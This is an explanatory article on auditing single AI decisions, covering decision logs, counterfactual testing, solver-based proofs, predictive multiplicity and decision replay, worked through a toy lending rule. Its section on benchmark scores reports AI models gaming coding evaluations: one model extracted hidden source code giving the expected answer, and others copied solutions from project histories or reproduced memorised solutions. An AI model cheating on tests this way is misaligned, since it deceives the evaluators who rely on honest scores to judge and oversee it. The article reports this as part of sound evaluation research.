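# Auditing AI systems at the level of individual decisions

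## What it means to audit a single AI decision

A decision-level audit examines one output of an AI system against a stated standard. The output may be a refused loan, a self-driving car's move into a junction, or a notice that ends someone's benefit payments. The auditor tries to establish what the system did and whether the standard allowed it. This is separate from measuring the system's average performance, because a system that performs well on average can still make a bad decision.

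Human decision-makers have long had to answer for single decisions. A US judge, for example, must explain a criminal sentence so that the defendant can detect and challenge an error. A working group of lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center made an early attempt to apply this practice to machines. In *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017), Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues reviewed the situations in which US law requires people to explain their decisions. They found that these situations varied widely, but that the required content was largely consistent: an explanation had to show whether and how particular inputs affected the outcome. They argued that an AI system can usually provide this without anyone tracing the flow of bits through it, just as a judge can explain a sentence without describing the activity of her neurons.

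They also saw a practical obstacle in that a computer system keeps only what its designers chose to store, whereas people generally remember something of why they did a thing. The group therefore wanted designers to store enough data from each decision for someone to reconstruct and probe it afterwards. Overall performance figures could not replace this data, because they can show that a system is biased or dangerous but cannot establish blame or innocence in a particular case.

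### Decisions, systems and standards

A decision is an output that a system produces for one case and that a person or another machine acts on. A credit score sitting unread in a database is only an output. It becomes part of a decision when the lender sends a refusal based on it.

The system includes more than the model, which turns a description of the case into a score or a label. It also includes software that collects and cleans the inputs, a threshold that turns the score into a yes or a no, and often a member of staff who can overrule the result. Errors enter at all of these points. Mökander (2023), in *Auditing of AI*, retells a case from the writer Cathy O'Neil in which a woman with a competitive CV could not get a job because a data-scraping program had added to her file the alleged offence of someone with the same name and postcode. A vetting model could handle such a file as its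 designers intended and still produce the wrong result. Judson, Elacqua and colleagues (2023), in *'Put the Car on the Stand'*, built a similar example in software, in which a model for classifying health risks is itself correct but the code around it misuses it.

The auditor has to decide at the start where the system ends, and the law does not always specify this. New York City, for example, requires a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, note that the city's rules don't make clear whether the audit covers the tool alone, the whole hiring process or some part of it.

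*Guidelines for auditing management systems* (International Organization for Standardization, 2026) defines an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process. The auditor gathers objective evidence and determines how far it fulfils the "audit criteria", a set of requirements used as a reference. These requirements can come from sources such as statutes, regulations and an organisation's own policies. Comparing the evidence with the criteria yields a finding of conformity or nonconformity. An internal audit can be independent, but the person who examines a decision should not be the one responsible for it.

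ISO's definition sets no minimum size for the thing being audited, though ISO had organisations in mind and most writers on AI auditing look at whole systems or firms. Cen and Alur classify audits that respond to a specific event as retrospective audits, which evaluate a system's past behaviour.

A usable standard has to be checkable. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) calls for criteria that let an auditor form an unambiguous opinion from the available evidence. "Give no weight to the applicant's postcode" meets this requirement, whereas "treat applicants fairly" is too vague. The paper also calls for a definite outcome, such as pass or fail, while a risk assessment can end in an open list of concerns.

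### A small lending rule

Suppose a lender describes every applicant by five features, each of which is 1 (yes) or 0 (no):

- I: sufficient income
- E: long employment
- S: savings
- Z: a favoured postcode
- D: a recent default on a debt

The lender approves an application if

3I + 2E + 2S + Z − 3D ≥ 4

and refuses it otherwise. Applicant A has long employment and a recent default, and 0 for everything else. A's score is 2 − 3 = −1. Applicant B has sufficient income and 0 for everything else, which gives a score of 3. The lender refuses both.

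The rule is simpler than any a bank would use, but only 32 different applicants are possible, so a reader can check any claim about it by hand.

### Five questions about one decision

Doshi-Velez and colleagues expected an explanation to answer at least one of three questions: what the main factors in the decision were, whether changing a particular factor would have changed the decision, and why two similar-looking cases got different decisions or two different-looking cases got the same one. An audit must also answer a question about the facts of the case and another about the standard used to judge the decision.

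| Question | Evidence that answers it | What the auditor must have |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | A decision record: the stored inputs, model version, settings, random seeds and outputs | The logs |
| Why? | A faithful explanation, meaning one that correctly describes what produced the output | The ability to run the system; often the model itself |
| What would have changed it? | The outputs for altered inputs | The ability to run the same version on inputs of the auditor's choice |
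| Was it permitted? | The standard, set beside the facts of the case | The record, and the standard in checkable words |
| Would it hold for nearly identical inputs? | Tests on similar cases, or a proof that covers all of them | Outputs for the tests; the model or program for a proof |

Establishing what happened is often harder than it looks. For applicant A, the record should contain the five feature values, the version of the rule in force that day and the score of −1. Without it, an auditor cannot tell whether the lender scored A's own file. Ordinary logs can hold much less. *Brain API* (2026), a preprint on software that controls which actions AI agents may take, compares two kinds of record on six questions an auditor might ask afterwards. All six could be answered from a full record of each decision, but only two from a conventional log, which notes that one proposed action passed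 or failed. The wide margin is unsurprising, because the designers of the fuller record also chose the questions. Still, the conventional log contained no information about the alternatives, and an auditor could not have re-derived the choice from it.

Asking why an AI system made a decision and asking what would have changed it can give different answers. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, looked for decisions that protected attributes such as sex, race and age had flipped, using US census income data as a stand-in for hiring data. One measure addressed the "why" question by calculating the share of a score that came from those attributes. It identified flipped decisions worse than guessing would, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.265, where guessing gets 0.5 and perfect sorting gets 1. Barach then replaced the protected attributes with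 the values of the favoured group, scored each case again and measured the size of the change. This second measure reached 0.963. That figure is partly a result of the study's design, since Barach defines a flipped decision by the same rerun, but the reason for the gap is sound. Age can account for most of the score of a candidate who is far below the threshold and would be rejected anyway, while a small contribution can decide the outcome for a candidate just below it.

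The question "Was it permitted?" differs from the other four because experiments on the system cannot answer it without a standard that the auditor brings from outside.

The question about nearly identical inputs matters because inconsistent decisions are suspicious. Doshi-Velez and colleagues note that if a lender gives different answers to two apparently identical applicants, the decision may have depended on something irrelevant or on chance. But someone has to decide what counts as nearly identical, and the choice matters. Two camera images might count if they differ slightly in brightness. In the lending rule, even the smallest possible change is large, such as adding a default to a record that had none.

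### What the auditor has to see

Auditors often get less access than they want. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) sort access into levels in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. With black-box access, an auditor can only submit inputs and see outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities behind an output. White-box access lets the auditor examine the whole model, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training). Outside-the-box access provides context through source code, documentation, training data and deployment details.

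An auditor can learn a lot from outputs alone. Cen and Alur argue that auditors should, at a minimum, be able to query the system, because the results come from the specific model under audit. Training data or a description of the architecture is weaker evidence, since the same data and architecture can yield many different models. Doshi-Velez and colleagues had already pointed out that if changing only the race in a loan application changes the decision, then race mattered, and an auditor can establish this without looking inside the system. For the lending rule, 32 queries would reveal all of its behaviour.

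Casper and colleagues are less satisfied with queries. Real systems have too many possible inputs to test them all, so the auditor has to guess which ones are relevant. A developer who knows the test cases can change the outputs for those cases without fixing the underlying fault. An auditor who can only query the system also cannot study the model separately from the filters around it. Even Cen and Alur concede that auditors cannot tell from outputs what the developers intended, and blame under much of US law depends partly on intent.

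The system an auditor can query today may not be the version that refused applicant A last March. If it isn't, the auditor will learn accurate facts about the wrong system. To audit that past decision, the auditor needs the stored record and a preserved copy of the version that ran.

Judson and colleagues use the program itself and logs of its inputs at the time of the decision. They analyse the code as it runs, so the analysis also covers faults in the steps before and after the model. The method requires whoever controls the program to hand it over.

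### What a solver can prove

An auditor who has the program can also prove things about it, whereas queries can only sample its behavior. The usual tool is an SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solver, which takes a set of logical and arithmetical constraints and either finds values that meet them all or proves that none exist.

An auditor might ask whether anyone with a recent default can get a loan under the lending rule. The auditor writes this query as constraints: I, E, S, Z and D are each 0 or 1, D = 1, and 3I + 2E + 2S + Z − 3D ≥ 4. The solver returns "satisfiable", which means that at least one set of values meets every constraint, and gives an example, I = E = S = 1 and Z = 0. This applicant scores 3 + 2 + 2 − 3 = 4, the minimum for a loan. The same applicant with a favoured postcode (Z = 1) would also get the loan, but the solver is only guaranteed to return one example and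 need not list that case.

Adding the constraint E = 0 restricts the query to people with a recent default and no long employment. Their score cannot exceed 3 + 2 + 1 − 3 = 3, so the solver returns "unsatisfiable", meaning that no values meet the constraints. This result covers every applicant to whom the rule could apply, including those nobody thought to test, which is what "proof for all inputs" means. Here the proof saves the auditor from checking only eight cases, but with sixty yes-or-no features there would be more than a billion billion possible applicants. A solver can rule out whole groups of them at once by logic and arithmetic, though it will also fail on some queries of that size.

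Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a model or program has a stated property for every input in a stated set. The auditor states the property, for example "nobody with a recent default and without long employment gets a loan", and has the solver search for a violation. If the search is unsatisfiable, the property holds. If it is satisfiable, the solver returns a counterexample, a concrete case that breaks the property. With ordinary software, somebody must first turn the code into constraints. Judson and colleagues do this by symbolic execution, in which a tool follows the possible paths through a program, using symbols in place of concrete numbers, and collects the conditions along the way.

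The guarantee covers only what the auditor wrote down. A proof that assumes values of 0 or 1 does not extend to a file with a blank income field, and a proof about the program does not cover a loan officer's decision to overrule it. Judson and colleagues add that verification is undecidable in general, meaning that no method can settle the question for every program, and that it is often impractical even where it is possible. Writing down the property can be the hardest part, because the law or policy that determines what a decision should satisfy is often disputed.

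### Why an explanation is not yet a finding

In ISO's terms, an explanation is evidence. For example, "The default took three points off A's score" is a true statement about the lending rule, but it doesn't show whether the lender is allowed to count defaults this way or whether the default was actually A's.

Suppose the lender's written policy forbids loans to anyone with a recent default. Refusing A then conforms to the policy, but the rule does not, because the solver has produced an applicant with a default whom the lender would approve. Suppose instead that the standard is a regulation that bars lenders from counting defaults on very small debts, and that A's default was one of these. The refusal then rests on a forbidden ground, although the explanation is the same.

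Judson and colleagues describe a harder case. A self-driving car without the right of way enters a junction because it has registered another car's right-turn signal. The other car goes straight on and they collide. One possible explanation is that driving on would probably not cause a crash and would bring the car closer to its goal. Judson and colleagues observe that this explanation would be the same for a reasonably designed car and for one built to cause crashes, perhaps for insurance fraud. A court would treat the people responsible for those two cars very differently, so an investigator also has to find out how the car would have behaved if the signal, or the order of arrival, had been different.

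## Benchmark scores compared with audits of single decisions

The dispute about that car concerns a single journey, but its maker might respond by citing a low crash rate, which describes many journeys. Developers of AI systems often rely on similar figures from benchmark evaluations, in which they run the system on a fixed set of test cases and report its average performance.

### Averages and claims about one case

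Write f for the system, x for the description of a case and y for the correct output. Some kinds of case turn up more often than others, and a probability distribution P describes these frequencies. The system's accuracy is an expectation over P, meaning an average over all the cases P could produce:

accuracy(f) = the probability that f(x) = y, for a case (x, y) drawn from P

Nobody can observe this number directly. A benchmark score, the share of correct outputs on n test cases, is an estimate of it.

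A decision-level audit ends in a claim about a particular case x₀. The claim may concern x₀ alone, such as "the lender refused this applicant because of somebody else's default", or a region R of inputs around x₀, such as "f(x) = f(x₀) for every x in R". Neither claim refers to P. One counterexample in R refutes the second claim, however rare that case is, whereas a claim of 98% accuracy allows for some errors.

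A system with 98% accuracy on a benchmark will make about 200 errors in 10,000 independent cases from the same distribution as the benchmark, and the actual count will usually fall between 170 and 230. A lender could use that estimate to staff its complaints department, but the accuracy figure doesn't show which applicants will receive wrong decisions.

A system that passes every test can also still make errors. If an auditor runs n independent tests and the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 1,000 tests without a failure, the auditor can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.3%, which still allows about 3,000 failures in a million decisions. The bound applies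 only to cases drawn in the same way as the test cases, and it gives little assurance about an unusual applicant whom the sample would almost never include.

### The postcode and the sixteen profiles

In the lending rule, the four features other than postcode (income, employment, savings and default) can combine in 16 ways. The table gives the score for each combination before the rule adds anything for postcode.

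| Features present | Score with no default | Score with a default |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −3 |
| Employment or savings (two profiles) | 2 | −1 |
| Employment and savings | 4 | 1 |
| Income | 3 | 0 |
| Income, with employment or savings (two profiles) | 5 | 2 |
| Income, employment and savings | 7 | 4 |

A favoured postcode adds one point and the pass mark is 4, so postcode changes the outcome only when the other features add up to exactly 3. That happens for one profile out of 16, applicant B's, which has sufficient income and nothing else.

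Now suppose the lender serves two areas, only one of which has the favoured postcode. Applicants in the two areas have the same mix of the other four features, and 2% of applicants in each area have B's profile. The lender approves that 2% in the favoured area and refuses them in the other, but otherwise treats the two areas identically, so the approval rates differ by two percentage points. Postcode makes no difference for 98% of applicants, but B would have got the loan with the favoured postcode. Someone who saw only the gap in approval rates might conclude that postcode plays a minor part in the lender's decisions.

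An auditor who tests at random could miss this. If she draws 100 applicants and reruns each file with the other postcode, there is a 13% chance (0.98 to the power of 100) that no outcome changes.

### The audit as a hypothesis test

The strongest statistical form of an audit is a hypothesis test, which Cen and Alur describe in detail. The auditor first writes the requirement as a quantity g(f) that must not exceed zero. For a rule that approval rates in two groups may differ by at most η, g(f) is the gap minus η. She then chooses a null hypothesis, which she presumes true unless the evidence is strong enough to reject it. She also sets a tolerance, the highest acceptable chance of rejecting a true null hypothesis, and states her assumptions about how the cases arise. She collects evidence and applies the test only after completing these steps.

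This procedure requires the auditor to state choices that an ordinary benchmark report can leave vague. One is the null hypothesis, which determines who has the burden of proof. If the auditor presumes that the lender complies, the lender gains by disclosing as little data as it can, since thin evidence cannot overturn the presumption. If she presumes that the lender does not comply, it has a reason to hand over its data. Cen and Alur criticise New York City's hiring law for requiring a "statistically significant" audit without naming the null hypothesis. A significant result is evidence against the null hypothesis, so if the auditor presumes compliance, an honest employer could supply data forever without reaching significance.

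The test is still about a population when g is an average. Suppose the standard allows a gap of one percentage point between the two areas, the true gap is two points, and approval rates are around 40%. The auditor needs about 30,000 decisions from each area to have an 80% chance of detecting the breach with a 5% false-alarm rate. If the standard instead allows five points, the verdict that the lender complies is correct. Under either standard, B could learn how the postcode affected the decision by having the file rerun once.

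Cen and Alur's framework allows stricter requirements. They let g be a maximum, such as the worst harm over a chosen set of inputs, and they express individual fairness (like decisions for people who are alike in the relevant respects) in the same way. If the set contains only B's profile with each of the two postcodes, the auditor can check both and needs no statistics. For a large set, random samples are weak evidence about a maximum, because the auditor can use them to put an upper bound on the share of inputs that fail, as in the 3/n calculation, but not to rule out a single failure. Cen and Alur accept that a hypothesis test may not reveal whether a system made a mistake in a specific instance, and they suggest a more localised audit for that.

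### Equally accurate models that disagree

Somebody also has to choose the lending rule. Suppose the lender removes postcode from the rule and must decide whether to keep the pass mark at 4 or lower it to 3. The table shows that this affects only people with B's profile. If half of them would repay a loan, the two versions are equally accurate, because a pass mark of 4 wrongly refuses the half who would repay and a pass mark of 3 wrongly approves the half who would not. An accuracy benchmark therefore cannot show which version is better, even though B gets a loan only under the lower pass mark.

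Predictive multiplicity occurs when about equally accurate models decide the same person's case differently. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun, 2019) gives an extreme example with 100 people in four groups of 25. No linear model (one that adds up weighted features) can get more than three of the groups right. Four different models achieve this, each wrong about a different group. All four are 75% accurate, but any two disagree about 50 people, and the choice of model affects the prediction for all 100.

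Marx and colleagues then measured the problem in eight datasets on criminal defendants and prisoners in the United States. One dataset covered 5,380 people and came from the news organisation ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS, a tool that courts use to assess risk. The task was to predict from 18 features whether the police would arrest each person again. An optimisation program found the linear model with the fewest errors, which was wrong about 32.7% of the people it was fitted to and 33.4% of those held back for testing. The researchers counted as competitors all linear models whose error rate was at most one percentage point higher.

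They defined two measures over these competitors. Ambiguity is the share of people whose prediction at least one competitor would reverse. To calculate it, the program found, for each person, the most accurate model that reversed their prediction, then checked whether that model was within the one-point margin. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that would change if the developer switched to a single competitor. For the COMPAS data, ambiguity was 44% and discrepancy 17%. Across all eight datasets, ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53%. For predictions of arrest for violent crime, the choice of model affected 72.9% of African-Americans but 37.2% of white people.

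These are worst-case figures, from a search designed to find disagreement. When Marx and colleagues fitted 1,100 models by varying the settings of a standard method, ambiguity in the COMPAS data was only 10% and discrepancy 7%. A developer is more likely to come across models like these. But the models found by the first search also exist, and the researchers warn against using the easier method to certify that there is no multiplicity.

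Accuracy limits how often two models can disagree. If both answer yes or no, they can disagree about a person only if one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement cannot exceed the sum of their error rates. A model with 98% accuracy and a competitor with 97% can differ on at most 5% of cases. For the COMPAS model, the same reasoning gives a limit of about 66%, which is a weak constraint. Multiplicity is therefore most troubling where predictions are inaccurate, as they often are for people's future behaviour.

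A later study of one system in use is less alarming. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, studied RisCanvi, a recidivism risk tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009. They used records of about 17,500 releases to build 78 simple scoring models with similar accuracy and similar gaps in error rates between groups. The models weighted the features quite differently, but two models picked at random agreed about a randomly chosen person 91% of the time, and all 78 agreed about nearly 70% of people. Most disagreements were about people whose scores were close to the threshold.

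The 44% and 91% figures measure different things, so the two studies conflict less than they appear to. The figure most comparable to the 44% is the roughly 30% of people in Catalonia about whom the 78 models did not all agree. A search through every possible model would probably have found more such people. Singh and Castillo also imposed conditions that rule out many competing models, such as a rule that progress in rehabilitation could never raise someone's risk score. They suggest that such conditions may help explain the agreement.

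An auditor of one decision needs a measure that applies to one person. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, propose the conflict ratio, which is the share of comparable models that give the minority answer for that person. It is 0 if all the models agree and 0.5 if they split evenly. The result depends on how the auditor builds the models. In a test with artificial data, half of the cases were designed to have a 50/50 outcome. A set of 10,000 decision trees trained on one sample mostly agreed even about those cases, while 200 trees trained on random resamples of the data came close to the true conflict ratios. The researchers counted models as comparable if they were up to ten points less accurate than the best one, a much looser limit than the one point used by Marx and colleagues. They argue that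 the conflict ratio could help providers meet the EU AI Act's requirement for information on accuracy "for specific persons", though they concede that the Act does not specify how to choose those persons.

A decision with a high conflict ratio can still be correct. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), which looks at medical diagnosis, distinguishes accuracy, which is whether a prediction matches the truth, from multiplicity, which is whether an equally valid model would have made a different prediction. A disputed score also does not always lead to a different decision, since a member of staff may overrule it. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) notes that researchers have little evidence on whether multiplicity in scores affects final decisions.

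One response is for organisations to stop automating the disputed cases. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) points out that ambiguity is then the share of cases the system would leave undecided. Singh and Castillo prefer to give each prisoner the lowest risk score any of the 78 models produces, on the principle that doubt should favour the defendant. On people released in 2019, this policy was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 64.6% for their single models. But it missed 31% of those who returned to prison, while the single models missed 17%.

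### From a good score to a justified decision

A lender could defend its refusal of B with the following argument:

1. The system gave the correct output for 98% of its test cases.
2. The test cases are a fair sample of the applicants it decides on.
3. B is one of those applicants, so there is a 98% chance that the decision about B is correct.
4. A decision with a 98% chance of being correct is justified.

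Premises 1 and 2 are claims about measurement and could be false, but premise 3 fails even if they are true. It would hold for an applicant if the lender knew only that they had applied, but the lender has B's file. Suppose that everyone with B's profile would repay a loan and that the original rule is right about everyone else. The rule's accuracy in B's area is then exactly 98%, but it is wrong about every applicant with B's profile.

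The repayment rate among people with B's profile is also an average, but it is better evidence than the overall score because it uses more of what the lender knows. Any estimate has to come from other people, since nobody can observe whether B would have repaid a loan that B never received. The narrower group also reveals a problem that the overall score hides. If people in that group repay about half the time, whether B gets the loan depends on which of two equally good models the lender chooses, and the score gives no reason to choose the one that refuses B. Black and colleagues call this a "crisis of justifiability", and *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) applies the phrase to this same situation, in which one model denies a loan and an equally accurate one would grant it.

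Another reason to doubt premise 4 is that a correct prediction can rest on a forbidden ground. Suppose B would have defaulted. A benchmark would count the refusal as correct. But if the law bars lenders from using postcodes, the refusal would still break the law, because B's postcode decided the outcome.

A high score can justify choosing one system over another before anyone applies. A lender choosing between rules with 98% and 90% accuracy has a good reason to pick the first, other things being equal.

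### What single cases cannot show

Some faults cannot be seen in any single decision. The clearest example is disparate impact, where an apparently neutral practice harms one group much more than another. Suppose a lender refuses applicants with recent defaults, which are twice as common in one ethnic group as in another. An auditor who examines refusals one at a time may find that each rests on an accurate record and a permitted ground. To learn that the lender refuses far more people from the first group, she has to count refusals by group.

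Measuring error rates also takes many cases, and an auditor has to choose the right rates to measure. For people released in 2019, RisCanvi was 71.5% accurate and Singh and Castillo's lowest-risk policy was 71.2% accurate. But RisCanvi missed 84% of the people who later returned to prison. It reached its accuracy largely by predicting that people would not return, which was true of most of them. Nobody could have detected this from a single file or from the accuracy figure alone.

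Calibration, the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies, also can't be checked from a single decision. If a lender estimates that a borrower has a 70% chance of repaying, an auditor can't prove the estimate wrong from whether that borrower repays, because both repayment and default are compatible with it. The auditor has to look at many people who received the same estimate and check whether about 70% of them repaid.

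An auditor who wants to know how common an error or effect is has to draw cases at random, because hand-picked cases can mislead. A system with 98% accuracy makes 200 errors and 9,800 correct decisions in 10,000, so both its critics and its owner can find plenty of examples to support their case. Under the lending rule, an auditor who switches applicant A's postcode sees the score rise from −1 to 0 and the refusal stand, while another who switches applicant B's finds that the postcode decides the outcome. Both have reported accurately on one person, but neither knows how common the effect is.

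Deliberate selection is still the right method for some purposes. If the lender claims that postcode never affects an outcome, B's case alone disproves that claim. An auditor will find such a case sooner by looking at cases just below the pass mark than by sampling.

### The single judgments inside a benchmark score

Every benchmark score summarizes judgments about single cases. A person or program decides whether each output counts as correct, and if enough of these judgments are wrong, the score is wrong too.

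SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from open-source projects. A model receives the description of a fault and the project's code, and writes a repair that must pass tests the model has not seen. The best score had risen slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the problems. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least six experienced engineers examined each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in the tests or the description of at least 59.4% of these problems. In one problem, the tests required a function with a specific name that the description never mentioned, so a correct repair under any other name failed. In another, the tests covered three faults,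 but the description covered only one.

OpenAI chose these problems because a model struggled with them, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. But it amounts to 82 problems, which is about 16% of the full set even if the other 362 are sound.

The auditors also found misleading passes. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems the auditors had considered almost impossible. For one of these, the tests required a parameter that the description did not ask for, and the model's written reasoning included information about it from the software's release history. All the models OpenAI tested could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions, which means they had seen this material in training.

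OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a newer one, SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdraws that recommendation after a similar audit, which estimates that about 30% of the newer benchmark's tasks are broken. An automated filter picked out 286 of the 731 public tasks for closer review. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 tasks to be broken, while a separate panel of engineers counted 249. Careful reviewers can evidently disagree about single cases, and the 445 tasks that the filter passed over may contain further faults. Some of the broken tasks had tests so lenient that incomplete repairs could pass.

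*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an individual's audit of the whole set, estimates that 15–24% of the tasks are unsolvable. "Unsolvable" is a narrower category than "broken", which also includes tasks that are too easy to pass because their tests are lenient. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models were copying solutions from the projects' edit histories.

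How evaluators treat this kind of shortcut can affect a score more than anything else in the calculation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. In June, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

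METR normally counts runs with cheating as failures, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes raised the estimate to more than 270 hours. Leaving them out produced 71 hours, with a wide interval from 13 to 11,400 hours because little data remained for several of the most informative long tasks. The estimate changed by a factor of more than twenty depending only on how METR classified these runs. METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, but based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied.

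## Reconstructing a decision from records and questioning the program

Anyone judging a single output, such as a model's repair in a coding test or a refused loan, must first establish what the system received and what it did. With good records, an auditor can replay the decision by running the same program on the same inputs and checking that the output is the same. She can then change an input and run the program again to investigate questions that nobody had in mind when the lender designed its logs.

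### What a decision record has to hold

A replay needs more than the applicant's features and the result. The table lists what the lender should store and uses an example based on the lending rule to show how the audit fails without it.

| Item in the record | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Inputs as received | A's file shows a default, but not the credit agency's entry behind it. The auditor can't tell whose default it was. |
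| Preprocessing code | The lender used to count defaults from the past six years and now counts three. A's default is four years old, so today's code gives a score of 2, where the lender computed −1. |
| Model version | The lender has since dropped postcode from the rule. The auditor wrongly concludes that B's postcode made no difference. |
| Threshold | The lender has since lowered the pass mark from 4 to 3. B's score of 3 now earns a loan, and the old refusal looks like a malfunction. |
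| Random seed | The lender approves one in twenty low-scoring applicants at random, to learn who repays. The auditor can't tell whether B simply lost the draw or the lender repeated the draw until B lost. |
| Human overrides | A loan officer refused someone who scored 5. The replay ends in an approval, and the auditor looks for a fault in the program. |

The missing model version is the most dangerous of these gaps because the replay can still match the record exactly. B does not have the favoured postcode, so both the old rule and the new one give B a score of 3 and refuse the loan. If the auditor switches B's postcode, however, the old rule approves the loan and the new one still refuses it. A matching output is therefore weak evidence that the auditor has the right program, especially when there are only two possible outputs.

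A program that makes random choices can compute all its random-looking numbers from one starting number, the seed, so anyone who has the seed can repeat the decision. But a lender that picks its own seeds can try thousands of them in a few minutes and keep one that produces the result it wants. To prevent this, the seed should depend partly on something the lender doesn't control, such as a number the applicant writes on the form.

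Real systems have far more to store. *Black box algorithms and the rights of individuals* (Gryz and Rojszczak, 2021) describes a song recommender built for KKBOX, an Asian streaming service. Its designers computed new features from the raw listening data, such as the number of songs per session, and so increased the number of features about tenfold to 185. Some of the computed features were among the most important. The final prediction was a weighted average of five models' outputs, and the system included a forest of more than 1,000 decision trees. An auditor would need more than the raw data to reproduce a recommendation, but would still need that data to find errors in how the 185 features were computed.

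### Whether logs and certificates can replace explanations

Gryz and Rojszczak take this example as evidence that nobody can explain such a model meaningfully to an ordinary user. They still think people should be able to challenge automated decisions, and they suggest two tools that the software industry already uses.

One tool is an event log, like an aircraft's flight recorder. People who challenged a decision would see the key parameters behind it, and a regulator would see more. Logging is inexpensive, and a public body could hold the logs so the company could not alter them. The other tool is certification, in which an outside body checks how a company built and tested the system and confirms its reliability statistically. The law could then presume that a certified system's decisions are correct unless the person affected proves a malfunction.

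Gryz and Rojszczak raise serious objections to their own proposals. A deep neural network has no readable reasons to log. If a model keeps learning, the parameters worth recording will change, and its output may depend on a long history of earlier decisions. Even a detailed log may be of little use to someone without access to the program.

The objection about readable reasons applies to a log of reasons, but a log for replay doesn't need them. It stores the inputs, the program version and the random seed, so nobody has to guess in advance which factors will matter. A lender can preserve a neural network's weights just as it can preserve the five numbers in the lending rule. A model that keeps learning is harder, because the lender has to be able to restore the version that existed at the time of each decision. Replay does not resolve the objection about access to the program.

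Certification is less useful to a person with a complaint. Statistical reliability is an average, so it cannot settle whether the decision about B was right. The legal presumption would also require B to prove a malfunction when there was none, since the program applied the lender's rule exactly as written. Gryz and Rojszczak concede that a certificate would not tell people why they got one outcome instead of the one they expected. Formal certification is also slow and expensive, and a certificate that nobody has tampered with the code does not rule out bad input data.

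An auditor who has both a log and the preserved program can find out how the program would have acted on different facts. This can support an explanation that neither the log nor the program provides alone. Judson and colleagues developed a method for this, with a tool called soid, and compare the method to cross-examining a witness.

### Turning a program into a formula

The method begins with symbolic execution, which converts the program into a formula that an SMT solver can handle. Suppose the lender's program works like this:

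1. Set the score to 3I + 2E + 2S + Z.
2. If D = 1, subtract 3 from the score.
3. If the score is at least 4, approve. Otherwise refuse.

With symbols in place of the five feature values, the score after the first line is the expression 3I + 2E + 2S + Z, or s for short. At the second line, D could be 0 or 1, so the tool follows both branches and notes the condition for each. Both branches split again at the third line, which makes four paths. Joining them with "or" (∨), and the conditions within each path with "and" (∧), gives a formula for the whole program:

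Π = (D = 1 ∧ s − 3 ≥ 4 ∧ approve)
∨ (D = 1 ∧ s − 3 < 4 ∧ refuse)
∨ (D = 0 ∧ s ≥ 4 ∧ approve)
∨ (D = 0 ∧ s < 4 ∧ refuse)

Each "if" can double the number of paths, so a program with thirty of them could have more than a billion. This is one reason it is often impractical to prove things about a whole program. An investigation of one decision has fewer paths to consider, because the logs fix most of the inputs. At each branch, the tool uses the solver to find which directions are still possible and drops the rest. With all of A's features fixed, only the path in the second line of the formula is left.

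### "Did", "might" and "would"

The investigator can now ask three types of question. In these questions, φ stands for the scenario she wants to examine, F for the exact facts in the log, and β for the behaviour she is asking about. The symbol ¬ means "not" and → means "if … then".

| Question | Condition for the answer "yes" |
|---|---|
| Did the program do β? | (φ ∧ Π) → β is true for all values, where φ fixes every input as logged |
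| Might it have done β? | Some values satisfy φ ∧ ¬F ∧ Π ∧ β |
| Would it have done β? | (φ ∧ ¬F ∧ Π) → β is true for all values |

For a "might" or "would" question, she relaxes some of the logged facts, for example by letting D be either 0 or 1. The term ¬F excludes the case that actually happened, so the answer depends only on the alternatives.

Judson and colleagues write the "might" formula as X ∧ (X → β), where X stands for φ ∧ ¬F ∧ Π. This simplifies to X ∧ β, because if X is true and X implies β, then β is also true. The answer to a "might" question is therefore yes if the scenario, program and behaviour can all hold together. For a "would" question, the solver searches for a counterexample, as in formal verification, which here is a case that satisfies X but not β.

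Applicant A has long employment and a recent default. The investigator might proceed as follows:

- Did the program refuse A? Yes, with a score of −1.
- Might it have approved A if only the default were different? No. The only alternative is D = 0, which gives a score of 2.
- Might it have approved A if the default and the savings were both different? Yes. The solver returns D = 0 and S = 1, with a score of 4.
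- Would it have approved A, with savings and no default, whatever the postcode? Yes. The score is 4 or 5.

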